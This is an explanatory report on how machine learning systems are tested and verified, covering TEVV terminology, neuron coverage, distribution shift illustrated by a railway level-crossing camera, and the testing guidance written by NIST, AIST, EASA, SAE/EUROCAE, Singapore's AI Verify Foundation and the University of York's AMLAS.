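# Testing and verifying AI systems: guidance developed jointly by government, academia and industry

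## Why does a system that learns from data need different testing?

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) means finding out how well a system does what its makers promised and what its users need. Software engineers have decades of practice at it, but most of their methods assume that a person wrote the rules the software follows. In machine learning, a developer instead collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples.

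Government agencies, universities and companies have together written guidance on how to test systems that learn from data and how much confidence a good result justifies. The groups include a consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Japanese research institute AIST, the European aviation regulator EASA alongside industry standards committees, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The hardest technical problem they face is that behaviour learned from one set of data may not hold when conditions change, and a good test score can hide this.

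### What the words mean

NIST's *Outline* (2025) distinguishes between the TEVV terms, which people often use interchangeably. It is the plan for a future standard, and NIST still listed it as an outline at the end of July 2026. Suppose a railway operator buys a camera system for a level crossing, where a road runs across the tracks. The system labels each image "clear" or "obstructed", and the contract requires it to be right on at least 95% of an agreed set of test images.

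Evaluation is the broadest of the terms and covers any documented determination, by numbers or by judgement, of how far something meets a set of criteria. Interviewing signallers about whether the alarms help them is an evaluation. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure that measures a defined characteristic, such as running 10,000 labelled images through the camera system and counting the right answers. Verification is an evaluation that checks whether the system meets its written specification, here the 95%. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use, so the evaluator has to know what crosses here, at what hours, and what would happen if the system missed a lorry. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the people who wrote the specification left out something that matters at the crossing.

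The line between verification and validation is a little blurred in practice. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clinician who demands a certain level of accuracy. They count checking that accuracy as validation because the user set the requirement. Under NIST's wording, checking the same figure becomes verification once someone has copied it into a specification. The label matters less than knowing whether the number came from a document or from the place where the system will work. NIST's definitions may also change, since it asked for comments on them in August 2026 with its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

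Assurance is confidence that a system has a required property, justified by evidence and argument. A score of 96% is evidence, but it contributes to assurance only when somebody can explain why 96% on those images is a reason to expect few missed vehicles at this crossing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the camera, the top claim might be that it can safely control the barriers at one named crossing. Supporting claims would cover the error rate, what the barriers do when the camera fails and how staff respond, each with its own evidence. If the operator moves the camera to a different crossing, the safety case needs new work even though the software is identical.

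### What ordinary testing relies on

A payroll program has a specification that determines the right answer for every input, such as the pay due for given hours and a given tax code. Nobody can write a specification that defines "a person on the track" in terms of pixels. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* that the decision logic of a deep learning model is implicit in its parameters, with no explicit control flow for a tester to read. Without a specification, people have to supply the right answers by labelling the test data by hand, which is slow and expensive. NIST regards formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, as generally unachievable for large models, and expects evaluators to end up with likelihoods more often than certainties.

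When the correct answers are missing, testers can compare several models with each other. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, reasoned that if one driving network steers left and others steer right on the same image, at least one is probably wrong. Their program altered inputs to cause such disagreements and found thousands of errors across 15 neural networks (models built from many small arithmetic units called neurons). In one case, a network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share, because their outputs don't disagree.

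Ordinary testing also relies on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. If a payroll program has a branch for employees over 70 and no test reaches it, the coverage report shows that the branch is untested. Code coverage is close to useless for neural networks. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code. This happens because the code is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and the numbers passing through it are what differ between decisions.

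Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. By that measure, the single random input covered less than 10%. But it can be too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two inputs achieved 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and that testing found more corner cases after coverage had reached 100%.

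Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of deep learning models, and they still list the link between coverage and what testers want to find out as an open problem. A more recent measure, Neural Coverage, drops the threshold and looks at how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding test inputs can lower this coverage. For example, two inputs that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more that drive it to +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

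The designers of Neural Coverage tried to fix this by counting an input only if it raises the total. The result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the value varied by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues grant that it could still steer a program that generates test inputs, which seems fair. But it doesn't work as a replacement for code coverage, and they cite earlier studies in which higher coverage of other kinds did not reliably go with better models.

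Training data also determine how a learning system behaves, so retraining the crossing camera on different images changes the system even if the code stays the same. Adel and colleagues conclude that the data need testing as well as the model. Validation checks whether the data suit the task (whether the images come from crossings like this one), and verification checks whether the data are correct (whether each label matches its image). Some models also keep adjusting to new data after release, so last year's test result may no longer describe the current system. NIST warns that even when a model stays fixed, its surroundings can change in ways that alter the statistics it depends on.

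### Distribution shift

The usual way to test a learned model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part. This estimates generalisation, meaning performance on inputs that were not used in training. The estimate is good for new inputs from the same source, but it does not guarantee anything about performance on inputs from elsewhere.

Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer to it. Let P be the distribution behind the tested data, which gives the frequency of each pair of *x* and *y*, and let Q be the distribution that the system meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives essentially this definition under the name "dataset shift". The frequency of a pair breaks down in two ways:

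P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of an input given the answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies the main kinds of shift by which factor changes while the other stays the same.

In covariate shift the inputs change, so Q(*x*) differs from P(*x*), but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. At the crossing, fog might change the images without changing which ones show a person. Performance can still suffer, because real models don't give the best possible answer to every input, and they tend to be weakest on the kinds of input that were rare in training. A model that did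 would remain the best available, though its accuracy could still drop where the images are ambiguous.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs. Q(*y*) differs from P(*y*), while the inputs within each class look as they did before. It is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". Adel and colleagues describe how it could arise with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. People seldom have a scan without a reason, so a collection of scans may hold many more patients than healthy people. Label shift can also make a detector's alarms much less reliable. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real obstructions and wrongly flags 1% of clear images. About 99% of its alarms are correct on a test set in which half the images show an obstruction, but only about 8% are correct at a crossing where one image in a thousand does. Overall accuracy rises from 94.5% to 99%, so an operator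 who watched accuracy alone would think the system had improved.

With concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so Q(*y* | *x*) differs from P(*y* | *x*). Suppose the railway used to treat a maintenance trolley parked beside the track as clear, and a new rule counts it as an obstruction. The correct label for every image of such a trolley changes. In the extreme case all the labels flip, and a model that was always right becomes always wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of that sort. It can also be the hardest to notice. If the images look the same as before, the change can't be detected from them, and somebody has to check fresh answers against the current rules.

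The boundaries between these kinds of shift are not fully settled. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), for instance, divides concept shift in two, depending on whether the frequency of inputs or the frequency of answers stays fixed. A real change can also combine several kinds. Fog changes the inputs, and it may also keep pedestrians at home, which changes the class frequencies.

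### Day and night at the crossing

Suppose the crossing detector is 98% accurate by day and 80% accurate by night. The supplier's test set is 90% daytime images, so the measured accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

The contract asked for 95%, and the system passes verification. But this crossing is on a freight line with most of its traffic after dark, and only 40% of the images in use are daytime ones:

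0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 80% = 87.2%

The model has not changed, but its errors have risen from 38 to 128 in every thousand images. If the operator needs 95% accuracy in service, the system fails validation. The nine-point loss is the change in the daytime share (50 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between day and night accuracy (18 points), so a detector that did equally well in both would lose nothing. This is covariate shift, because an image shows whether it is day or night, and darkness does not change what counts as an obstruction. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* uses the more specific term sub-population shift, which means that the groups stay the same but their shares change.

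A larger test set with the same mix of images would not have closed the nine-point gap. With 10,000 independent images, the margin of sampling error around 96.2% is about 0.4 points either way, and a million images would only shrink that margin. With a record of the time of day for each image, the tester could have calculated the 87.2% from the existing results, although the night figure would rest on only 1,000 images and have a margin of about 2.5 points. Reweighting the results cannot produce an accuracy for snow if the test set contains no images of snow.

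A claim about accuracy means little without the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) of a system, or of its learned component, is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For the camera, an ODD might specify the hours of operation, the weather, the mounting height and the kinds of obstruction it has to recognise.

Guidance on testing learned systems has to address which conditions the developer promised the system would handle, what evidence covers those conditions (including the rare ones), and what happens when the system encounters something outside them.

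## Which collaborations have written testing guidance, and how do they work?

Several bodies have written testing guidance, and they divide the work between government, universities and industry in different ways. In some, company engineers write the text with officials or public researchers, while in others an agency writes it and everybody else sends comments. Both kinds of document can list many participating organisations, so readers can learn little from the list about who chose the wording. They can learn more by asking who drafted the document, who paid for it, who made the final decision and who only gave an opinion.

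By that test, the guidelines from Japan's AIST, the research reports that EASA commissioned or co-wrote, and the aviation standard from SAE and EUROCAE count as jointly written. NIST's current drafts on testing are agency documents that outsiders have commented on. EASA's proposed rules are in between, because companies helped EASA prepare them before the public saw them.

### NIST's consortium

NIST announced its consortium in February 2024, according to MeriTalk (2026), and more than 280 organisations eventually joined. They include state and local governments, nonprofits, and large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. ExecutiveGov (2026) gives the founding year as 2023.

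An organisation that wants to join sends NIST a letter describing the roles it could play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would contribute. NIST planned to review new letters about twice a year, starting in June 2026, and to select members on a first-come, first-served basis. A new member then signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner, so members cover their own costs.

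First-come selection is simple, but it doesn't balance the sectors. A company with staff who follow government notices can probably apply faster than a university department.

In May 2026 NIST widened the consortium's scope to AI measurement, adoption and innovation, and reorganised it into six task groups. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. ExecutiveGov describes what each group will do:

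- The TEVV zero draft group will provide tools for verification and validation, and will also develop drafts of standards.
- The group on annotation for risks and validity will help to build a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, as part of a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA.
- The group on evaluation and measurement methods will collect the open questions in the science of evaluation and decide which ones matter most.
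- The group on bias effects and generative AI limitations will work with the research agency of the US intelligence services. It will look at misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses in language models that analysts might use.
- The documentation group will write standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group will share approaches to measurement and evaluation in that field.

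NIST decides who joins and what the groups work on. The members supply expertise and material, but it is less clear how much of the drafting they will do. The TEVV group is the best place to find out, because NIST had already started the document that this group is supposed to develop.

### How NIST writes a zero draft

A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST writes with public input and hands to a standards committee. These committees normally write the whole text themselves and have to reach consensus among the experts who attend, which can take a long time. NIST hopes that starting from a thorough draft will speed this up. It also wants to hear from people who develop, study or are affected by AI but don't usually sit on standards committees.

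NIST starts by proposing topics and asking the public which ones deserve priority, how broad each should be, and what existing material to build on. For each topic it selects, it publishes a concept paper that sets out a direction for the standard. It collects comments on the paper, writes an initial draft, and revises that draft through further rounds of comment. It then submits the draft to a standards developing organisation as a proposal for a new project. The organisation can decline the proposal, and if it accepts, its members will probably change the text. The outcome would be a voluntary consensus standard, which the members have agreed on and nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it.

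The pilot project covers two topics, and work on documentation is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists the facts that a developer should or could publish about a model or dataset. NIST released it as an initial public draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes it as the first document released in the pilot (*NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*, 2026).

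The TEVV draft has moved more slowly. When NIST (2025) announced the outline, it promised to consider comments received by 12 September 2025 for the initial public draft. More than ten months later, the document was still an outline. This may be partly because the subject is difficult. NIST put specific testing methods in an appendix to the outline because they vary so much and some are immature, and it asked reviewers whether there was a better way to handle them. NIST has since said that the draft will give organisations a general framework for planning their tests rather than focus on particular methods.

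NIST consulted organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies. The forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew on the technical expertise of its member firms. Such comments can influence the text of the standard, and NIST says it may acknowledge significant contributions, but the forum had no part in deciding which suggestions to accept.

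The new task group could involve companies more closely in the drafting. If its members write passages of the TEVV draft, the draft will be partly a joint document. But NIST has described zero drafts as ultimately its own proposals, whatever input they reflect, so for now it seems right to class this one as an agency document.

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework* (NIST AI 200-2) is a draft NIST publication that overlaps in subject with the pilot's two zero drafts but is separate from them. NIST accepted comments on it until 6 October 2026. Here too, outsiders could comment on the text but did not control it.

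### The changes of name at NIST

NIST has renamed both its consortium and its testing centre, and older documents use the old names. The centre, a government office that evaluates the most capable AI models, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when NIST renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its abbreviation has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. The consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026.

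In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 30 September, NIST had renamed a topic page dating from 2017 *Super intelligence*, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at every mental task, but a future NIST document about testing "SI" may well apply to ordinary systems such as the camera at the level crossing.

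### AIST's committee of experts

In Japan, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, brought together a committee of experts to write the guidance. In *AIセーフティに関する取り組み*, a presentation on AI safety work, Yutaka Oiwa of AIST (大岩, 2026) says that the committee began in 2018, that quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies have taken part, and that discussions have continued almost weekly since.

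In June 2020, a committee published the first edition of AIST's guideline on managing the quality of machine learning. For the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), the committee consisted of AIST, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and experts from companies and universities. These experts contribute as individual engineers, so a Toyota or Hitachi employee can be on the committee without the company having endorsed the guideline.

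AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), the committee's newest guideline, deals with AI that handles text and images together. At the back, it lists the committee's 23 members in fiscal 2025. Fourteen came from companies, including Toyota, Honda, Denso, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and IBM Japan. Five came from AIST, including the chair and vice-chair, and one from a nonprofit consortium. Only three came from academic institutions: Keio University, Tokyo University of Science and the National Institute of Informatics.

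A task force of 25 people worked on the details of the guidelines. Eleven were from AIST, 12 from companies, one from the nonprofit and one from the public agency that hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute. None were from universities, so academics seem to have had more of a role in oversight than in detailed writing. Some members held part-time research posts at AIST but are listed under their home organisations, so the division between AIST and industry is less sharp than it appears.

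Public money has supported much of the work. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that funds research, commissioned the committee's work until fiscal 2023, according to *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドラインとエコシステムの構築について* by AIST's standardisation officer (妹尾, 2024). The multimodal guideline came out of a newer NEDO contract on AI safety in fiscal 2025. AIST publishes the results as its own technical reports. It holds the copyright on the multimodal guideline, but anybody can reuse the text for free if they credit AIST.

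The fourth Japanese edition of the main guideline, from 12 December 2023, is still current. AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026), a May 2026 announcement of a course for practitioners, lists it as the latest, and the multimodal guideline also builds on it. Instead of writing a fifth edition, the committee has added separate guidelines for newer technology, starting in May 2025 with AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), on generative AI.

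The English text of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) is older than the current Japanese one. It is a translation of the third edition, which came out in Japanese in August 2022, and AIST's list of versions still marks the fourth English edition "to be published". A company outside Japan that says it follows the guideline may therefore be following an earlier edition than its Japanese partners.

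### EASA's research partners and its own rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which decides whether new aircraft systems are safe enough to approve, based its guidance on machine learning partly on research with companies. In 2020 it published a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up developing machine-learning systems for aircraft. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* credits the study with the first proposed guidelines for the safety of such systems. The study set out a framework for learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned actions that justify confidence in a component trained on data. Daedalean could bring practical experience to the study, but it also had a commercial interest in what EASA would later accept.

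Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), and the European Commission delegated management of the contract and the technical work to EASA. According to EASA, three organisations developed the report over two years: Airbus Protect, part of the Airbus group; Numalis, a French software company; and LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. They looked for concrete ways for an applicant to satisfy EASA on learning assurance. In particular, they studied how to check that a model generalises and is robust, and that its data are complete and representative.

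People outside EASA co-wrote both documents. Neither is a rule, and EASA can use as much or as little of either as it wants.

EASA develops its own guidance in a series of concept papers. It published Issue 2 in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, according to EASA (2026). It has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

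This notice is harder to classify because the drafting was partly joint, but the document belongs to EASA, which also decides what happens to it next. Under EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, the agency was to develop the text with external support and then open it to public consultation. That support came from a rulemaking group whose members include the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Thales, Boeing and the simulator manufacturer CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article for the aviation training industry. These organisations helped to develop the proposal before publication, while everybody else could comment from November to February.

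AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to put the general framework into practice in aviation. EASA had probably not published it by September 2026, since its conference paper from that month covers the first proposal and the new concept paper but does not mention the second proposal. The newest entry for public comment in a 31 May 2026 copy of EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes.

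### The joint aviation standards committee

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers also write their own standards, which regulators can then accept as a way of showing that a product complies with the rules. For machine learning, the US standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE combined their committees, G-34 and Working Group 114, in 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the joint committee's contributors as industry, authorities and universities.

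Industry leads the European group. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists one chair from Airbus and one from Thales. The secretary comes from Simmonds Precision Products, an equipment supplier, and the document editor from AVSI, a research cooperative of aerospace companies. EUROCAE doesn't pay the experts for their time, so in effect their employers fund most of the writing. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation itself gets 48% of its income from membership fees, 28% from a European Commission grant, 11% from training and 8% from sales of its documents.

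After EUROCAE approves a project, a working group writes a draft, and people outside the group can comment on it in an open consultation. The group then resolves the comments and finishes the text, which needs approval before publication. EUROCAE's Council, which the full membership elects every year, has the final say. Nineteen organisations had seats on the Council from May 2025 to April 2026. Most were manufacturers, airspace operators and other companies or public bodies in aviation. EASA, the regulator, had one seat, and no university had any. EASA also sits on the committee that advises the Council on technical matters.

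The joint committee has published two preparatory documents. The earlier one explains why existing aviation standards don't work well for machine learning. EUROCAE (2024) released the later one, a taxonomy, in December 2024 to give engineers a common classification of AI techniques. The main standard is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes the functions where a failure would be most dangerous.

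This standard was still unpublished in late October 2026. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation on 1 August 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to register and comment too. At that time the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The standard missed the June date, and EUROCAE's page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

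That date is probably approximate, and may mean "by the end of the year, if all goes well". The same page gives 31 December 2024 for the taxonomy, which came out on 12 December, and 31 December 2020 for the earlier document, which the committee's presentation dates to 30 April 2021. The companion document with worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to work without its examples for a while.

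### A foundation in Singapore and a university programme in York

Singapore's government wrote a testing framework and then brought in companies to help develop it. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital sector, released the AI Verify framework and software in 2022. A year later it set up a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, to develop them further. Companies join as members, and a smaller group of premier members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, helps set the foundation's direction. The software is open source, so outside programmers can also contribute code.

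The University of York in England and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, funded the Assuring Autonomy International Programme from 2018. Industrial partners supplied real systems and tried out methods on them, and York researchers wrote the guidance. Their best-known document, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from 2021, explains how to build a safety case for a component that learns from data. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since continued the work.

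### Where the documents stand

The table gives the most recent known status of each document and, for those still in preparation, the date of that information.

| Body | Country | Participants from government, academia and industry | Main document | Latest version and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with the NIST AI Consortium | United States | NIST, state and local governments; universities and nonprofits; Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others | TEVV zero draft | Agency document: outline from 2025, not yet a full draft on 30 July 2026 |
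| AIST's expert committee | Japan | AIST; Keio University, Tokyo University of Science, National Institute of Informatics; Toyota, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and others | *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* | Jointly written: 4th Japanese edition (December 2023) and 3rd English edition (January 2023), both published |
| EASA and Daedalean | European Union and Switzerland | EASA; no university named; Daedalean | Joint study on learning assurance | Jointly written: published in 2020 |
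| MLEAP project | European Union | EASA as manager, LNE; no university named; Airbus Protect, Numalis | Final report | Jointly written: published in 2024 |
| EASA's rulemaking group | European Union | EASA, US Federal Aviation Administration; no university named; Amazon, Boeing, Thales, CAE and others | NPA 2025-07 | Agency document with outside drafting help: proposed in November 2025; no sign of a second proposal by September 2026 |
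| SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 | United States and Europe | Aviation authorities; universities; Airbus, Thales and others | ED-324/ARP6983 | Jointly written: still a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December |
| AI Verify Foundation | Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority; no leading academic role; Google, IBM, Microsoft and others | AI Verify testing framework | Government text that the foundation now develops with its members: in use since 2022 |
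| Assuring Autonomy International Programme | United Kingdom | No leading government role; University of York; industrial partners | AMLAS | University text with industrial trials: published in 2021 |

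## What steps do the guidelines ask testers to take?

Before testing a learned system, testers have to decide what they want to find out and how to measure it. After the tests, they have to work out what the results mean for the place where the system will operate. Three documents guide testers through this work. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is a method for planning an assessment of any AI system. AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the safety case for one learned component. The US Department of Defense's guidebook is for government test teams, who already know how to test military equipment and need to know what changes when it contains AI.

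### Planning a test around its purpose

TEVV-Athlon has four stages, named in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026). In the first, "articulate and organize", an organisation states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them. In the second, "define and construct", it chooses what to measure and how. It carries out the measurements in the third, "apply and measure", and interprets them in the fourth, "synthesize and interrogate", to inform a decision.

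The planning produces a TEVV-Athlon, presumably named by analogy with multi-event contests such as the decathlon. NIST describes it as an assessment that tests AI systems through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which connect the data to the measurement concepts that the organisation cares about. The draft includes an example TEVV-Athlon and practical guidance on conducting one.

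In the level crossing example, suppose the railway operator wants to know whether the camera can control the barriers at night without a signaller checking every image. In the first stage, the operator would write down that objective. In the second, it might choose two concepts to measure: how reliably the camera detects obstructions after dark, and how well signallers respond to its alarms. One Block could be the share of obstructions the camera misses, and another could be the time a signaller takes to react. For an Event, the operator could run recorded night images through the camera system, using a set of labelled images and a scoring program as the Tools. Another Event could be a staged trial with a parked lorry and signallers on duty, with data taken from the control room's logs.

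In the third stage the operator runs both Events. The camera might score 80% accuracy on the recorded images, while the trial reveals that signallers have begun to ignore alarms because most of them are false. With only the image score, the operator would have had reason to buy a better camera, but the trial gives it reason to change how alarms reach the signaller as well. In the last stage the operator combines these findings, identifies what remains unknown (neither Event included snow, for example) and decides what to do. It might let the camera control the barriers by day and keep a signaller watching at night. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, thinks managers may need exactly this kind of uncomfortable answer, in which the system performs well in some conditions and there is too little evidence about others.

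NIST's 2025 outline also starts from an organisation's objectives, but it is more general. It does not prescribe test methods, because the field is changing too quickly for a detailed technical standard and because AI systems and their settings vary so much. NIST plans to explain the main concepts and their limits, and then what an organisation needs to run tests well, such as a budget, skilled staff and a way of responding to the findings. One appendix would work through practical examples. Another would list existing methods for testers to choose from, with the inputs each one requires, the situations it suits and its weaknesses.

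The outline also describes the limits of testing. Engineers usually test a complicated product one unit at a time, then test how the units work together. NIST explains that this often works badly for AI. Nobody can readily analyse what happens inside a large model, so it is hard to predict how the model will affect the software around it. People may also use the whole system in ways that change the results. Knowledge is split between companies too. The developer who understands the model may never learn how a customer's customer uses it, and that user, who knows the setting, lacks the developer's technical insight.

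The number of situations grows quickly too. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, ten kinds of obstruction and three camera positions make 600 combinations at the crossing, and 100 images of each would mean labelling 60,000. Few operators could afford to test in much more detail. NIST therefore expects evaluators to choose what to test according to risk and budget, and to explain their choice.

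Some objectives are hard to express as a measurement. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator could break down into detailed metrics for automated testing or keep as a broad idea and assess through a survey. Narrower measures tend to give more repeatable results, but they may miss part of what people meant by satisfaction. A badly chosen measure can also undermine a careful test. If an organisation defines the security of its system as the security of the model alone, its findings will leave out the surrounding infrastructure, where an attacker might get in.

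### Building the safety argument with the component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to show that a learned component is safe enough to be part of a particular system, whereas TEVV-Athlon lets an organisation pursue almost any objective. AMLAS divides the work into six stages with 17 activities, which developers carry out while they build the component. Engineers have since applied the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

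At the end of each stage, the developers take an argument template, which Hawkins and colleagues call a safety argument pattern, and fill it in with the evidence from that stage. They draw the argument as a diagram in a standard notation, with claims at the top and the evidence for them below. They also have to write down their assumptions, their trade-offs and what remains uncertain. Together, the arguments from all six stages form the safety case for the component.

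In the first stage, developers set the scope by defining the safety requirements that the learned component has to meet. They base these on earlier work by safety engineers, who have studied the whole system, listed its hazards, worked out how errors in the component could contribute to them, and decided how much risk is acceptable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing, its object detector has to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. This requirement describes what the car needs whatever technology the engineers choose, so it does not mention neural networks or accuracy scores.

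To write such a requirement, developers need descriptions of the component, the system around it and the environment. A second sensor that doesn't rely on machine learning may reduce what the component has to achieve alone. A human supervisor may help too, but Hawkins and colleagues caution that people can trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The setting can matter as much as the design. They point out that a model predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care is highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how many beds are free.

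The main claim of the argument from this stage is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. The argument also explicitly assumes that those requirements are the right ones. AMLAS does not justify this assumption, which needs its own argument and evidence in the safety case for the whole system. A developer could therefore complete every AMLAS activity and still produce an unsafe car if the original hazard analysis overlooked cyclists.

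In the second stage, the developers translate each requirement into terms that a model can satisfy and a tester can check. The object detector draws a rectangle, known as a bounding box, around each pedestrian it finds. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring that each box be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box can be at most 44 by 110.

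This is a precise test, but a detector that never draws a box would pass it, so the developers need another requirement for pedestrians the detector misses. AMLAS has a separate activity for catching such gaps, in which the developers validate the new requirements against the original safety requirements, the system's design and its environment. For a cancer screening system, the translated requirements would probably include the share of cancers the system must detect and the share of healthy patients it may wrongly flag. Those figures should take into account how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the output.

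In the third stage, the developers define what the data must contain, produce the data and validate them against that definition. For the crossing camera, they might require night images of every kind of obstruction that appears in the safety requirements. In the fourth stage, they create the model and test it as part of development, and in the fifth they verify it against the safety requirements from the second stage. In the sixth stage, they put the verified model into the system and test the combination. A crossing camera that recognises a lorry correctly can still cause an accident if its signal reaches the barrier too late.

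Developers may need to go through the stages several times. If verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, they can collect more rainy images, train a different model or reconsider the requirement. Developers could misuse the last option to excuse a poor detector, but each requirement exists to control the component's part in a hazard. They would therefore have to explain why a weaker requirement still controls it, and a reviewer could examine the explanation.

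AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before release. It covers only the learned component, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it without other safety standards. They don't give a figure for an acceptable level of risk, but suggest looking at the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the judgement of people who know the setting, such as experts and users.

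### Testing the model, the system and its operators

Unlike the developers of a single component, people who test military equipment have to find out whether soldiers, sailors or pilots can do their jobs with the whole system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which takes place while the government is still developing and buying a system, so the results can change the design.

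The department calls the guidebook "consensus-based" and says it reflects what people who work in test and evaluation currently agree on. The title page names only the office responsible for developmental testing, and that office's director, Christopher Collins, signed the executive summary. The guidebook therefore appears to be an agency document, even if contractors or university researchers helped form the consensus.

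Much of the guidebook is about machine learning. The department considers programs that follow rules written by people, including older kinds of AI, to be "just software" that needs no special test methods. It thinks comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many learned components, because they are sensitive to small changes in the input, they depend on their training data, and developers tend to revise them quickly. Test teams therefore have trouble drawing general conclusions from particular tests, and officials need those conclusions when deciding whether to buy a system.

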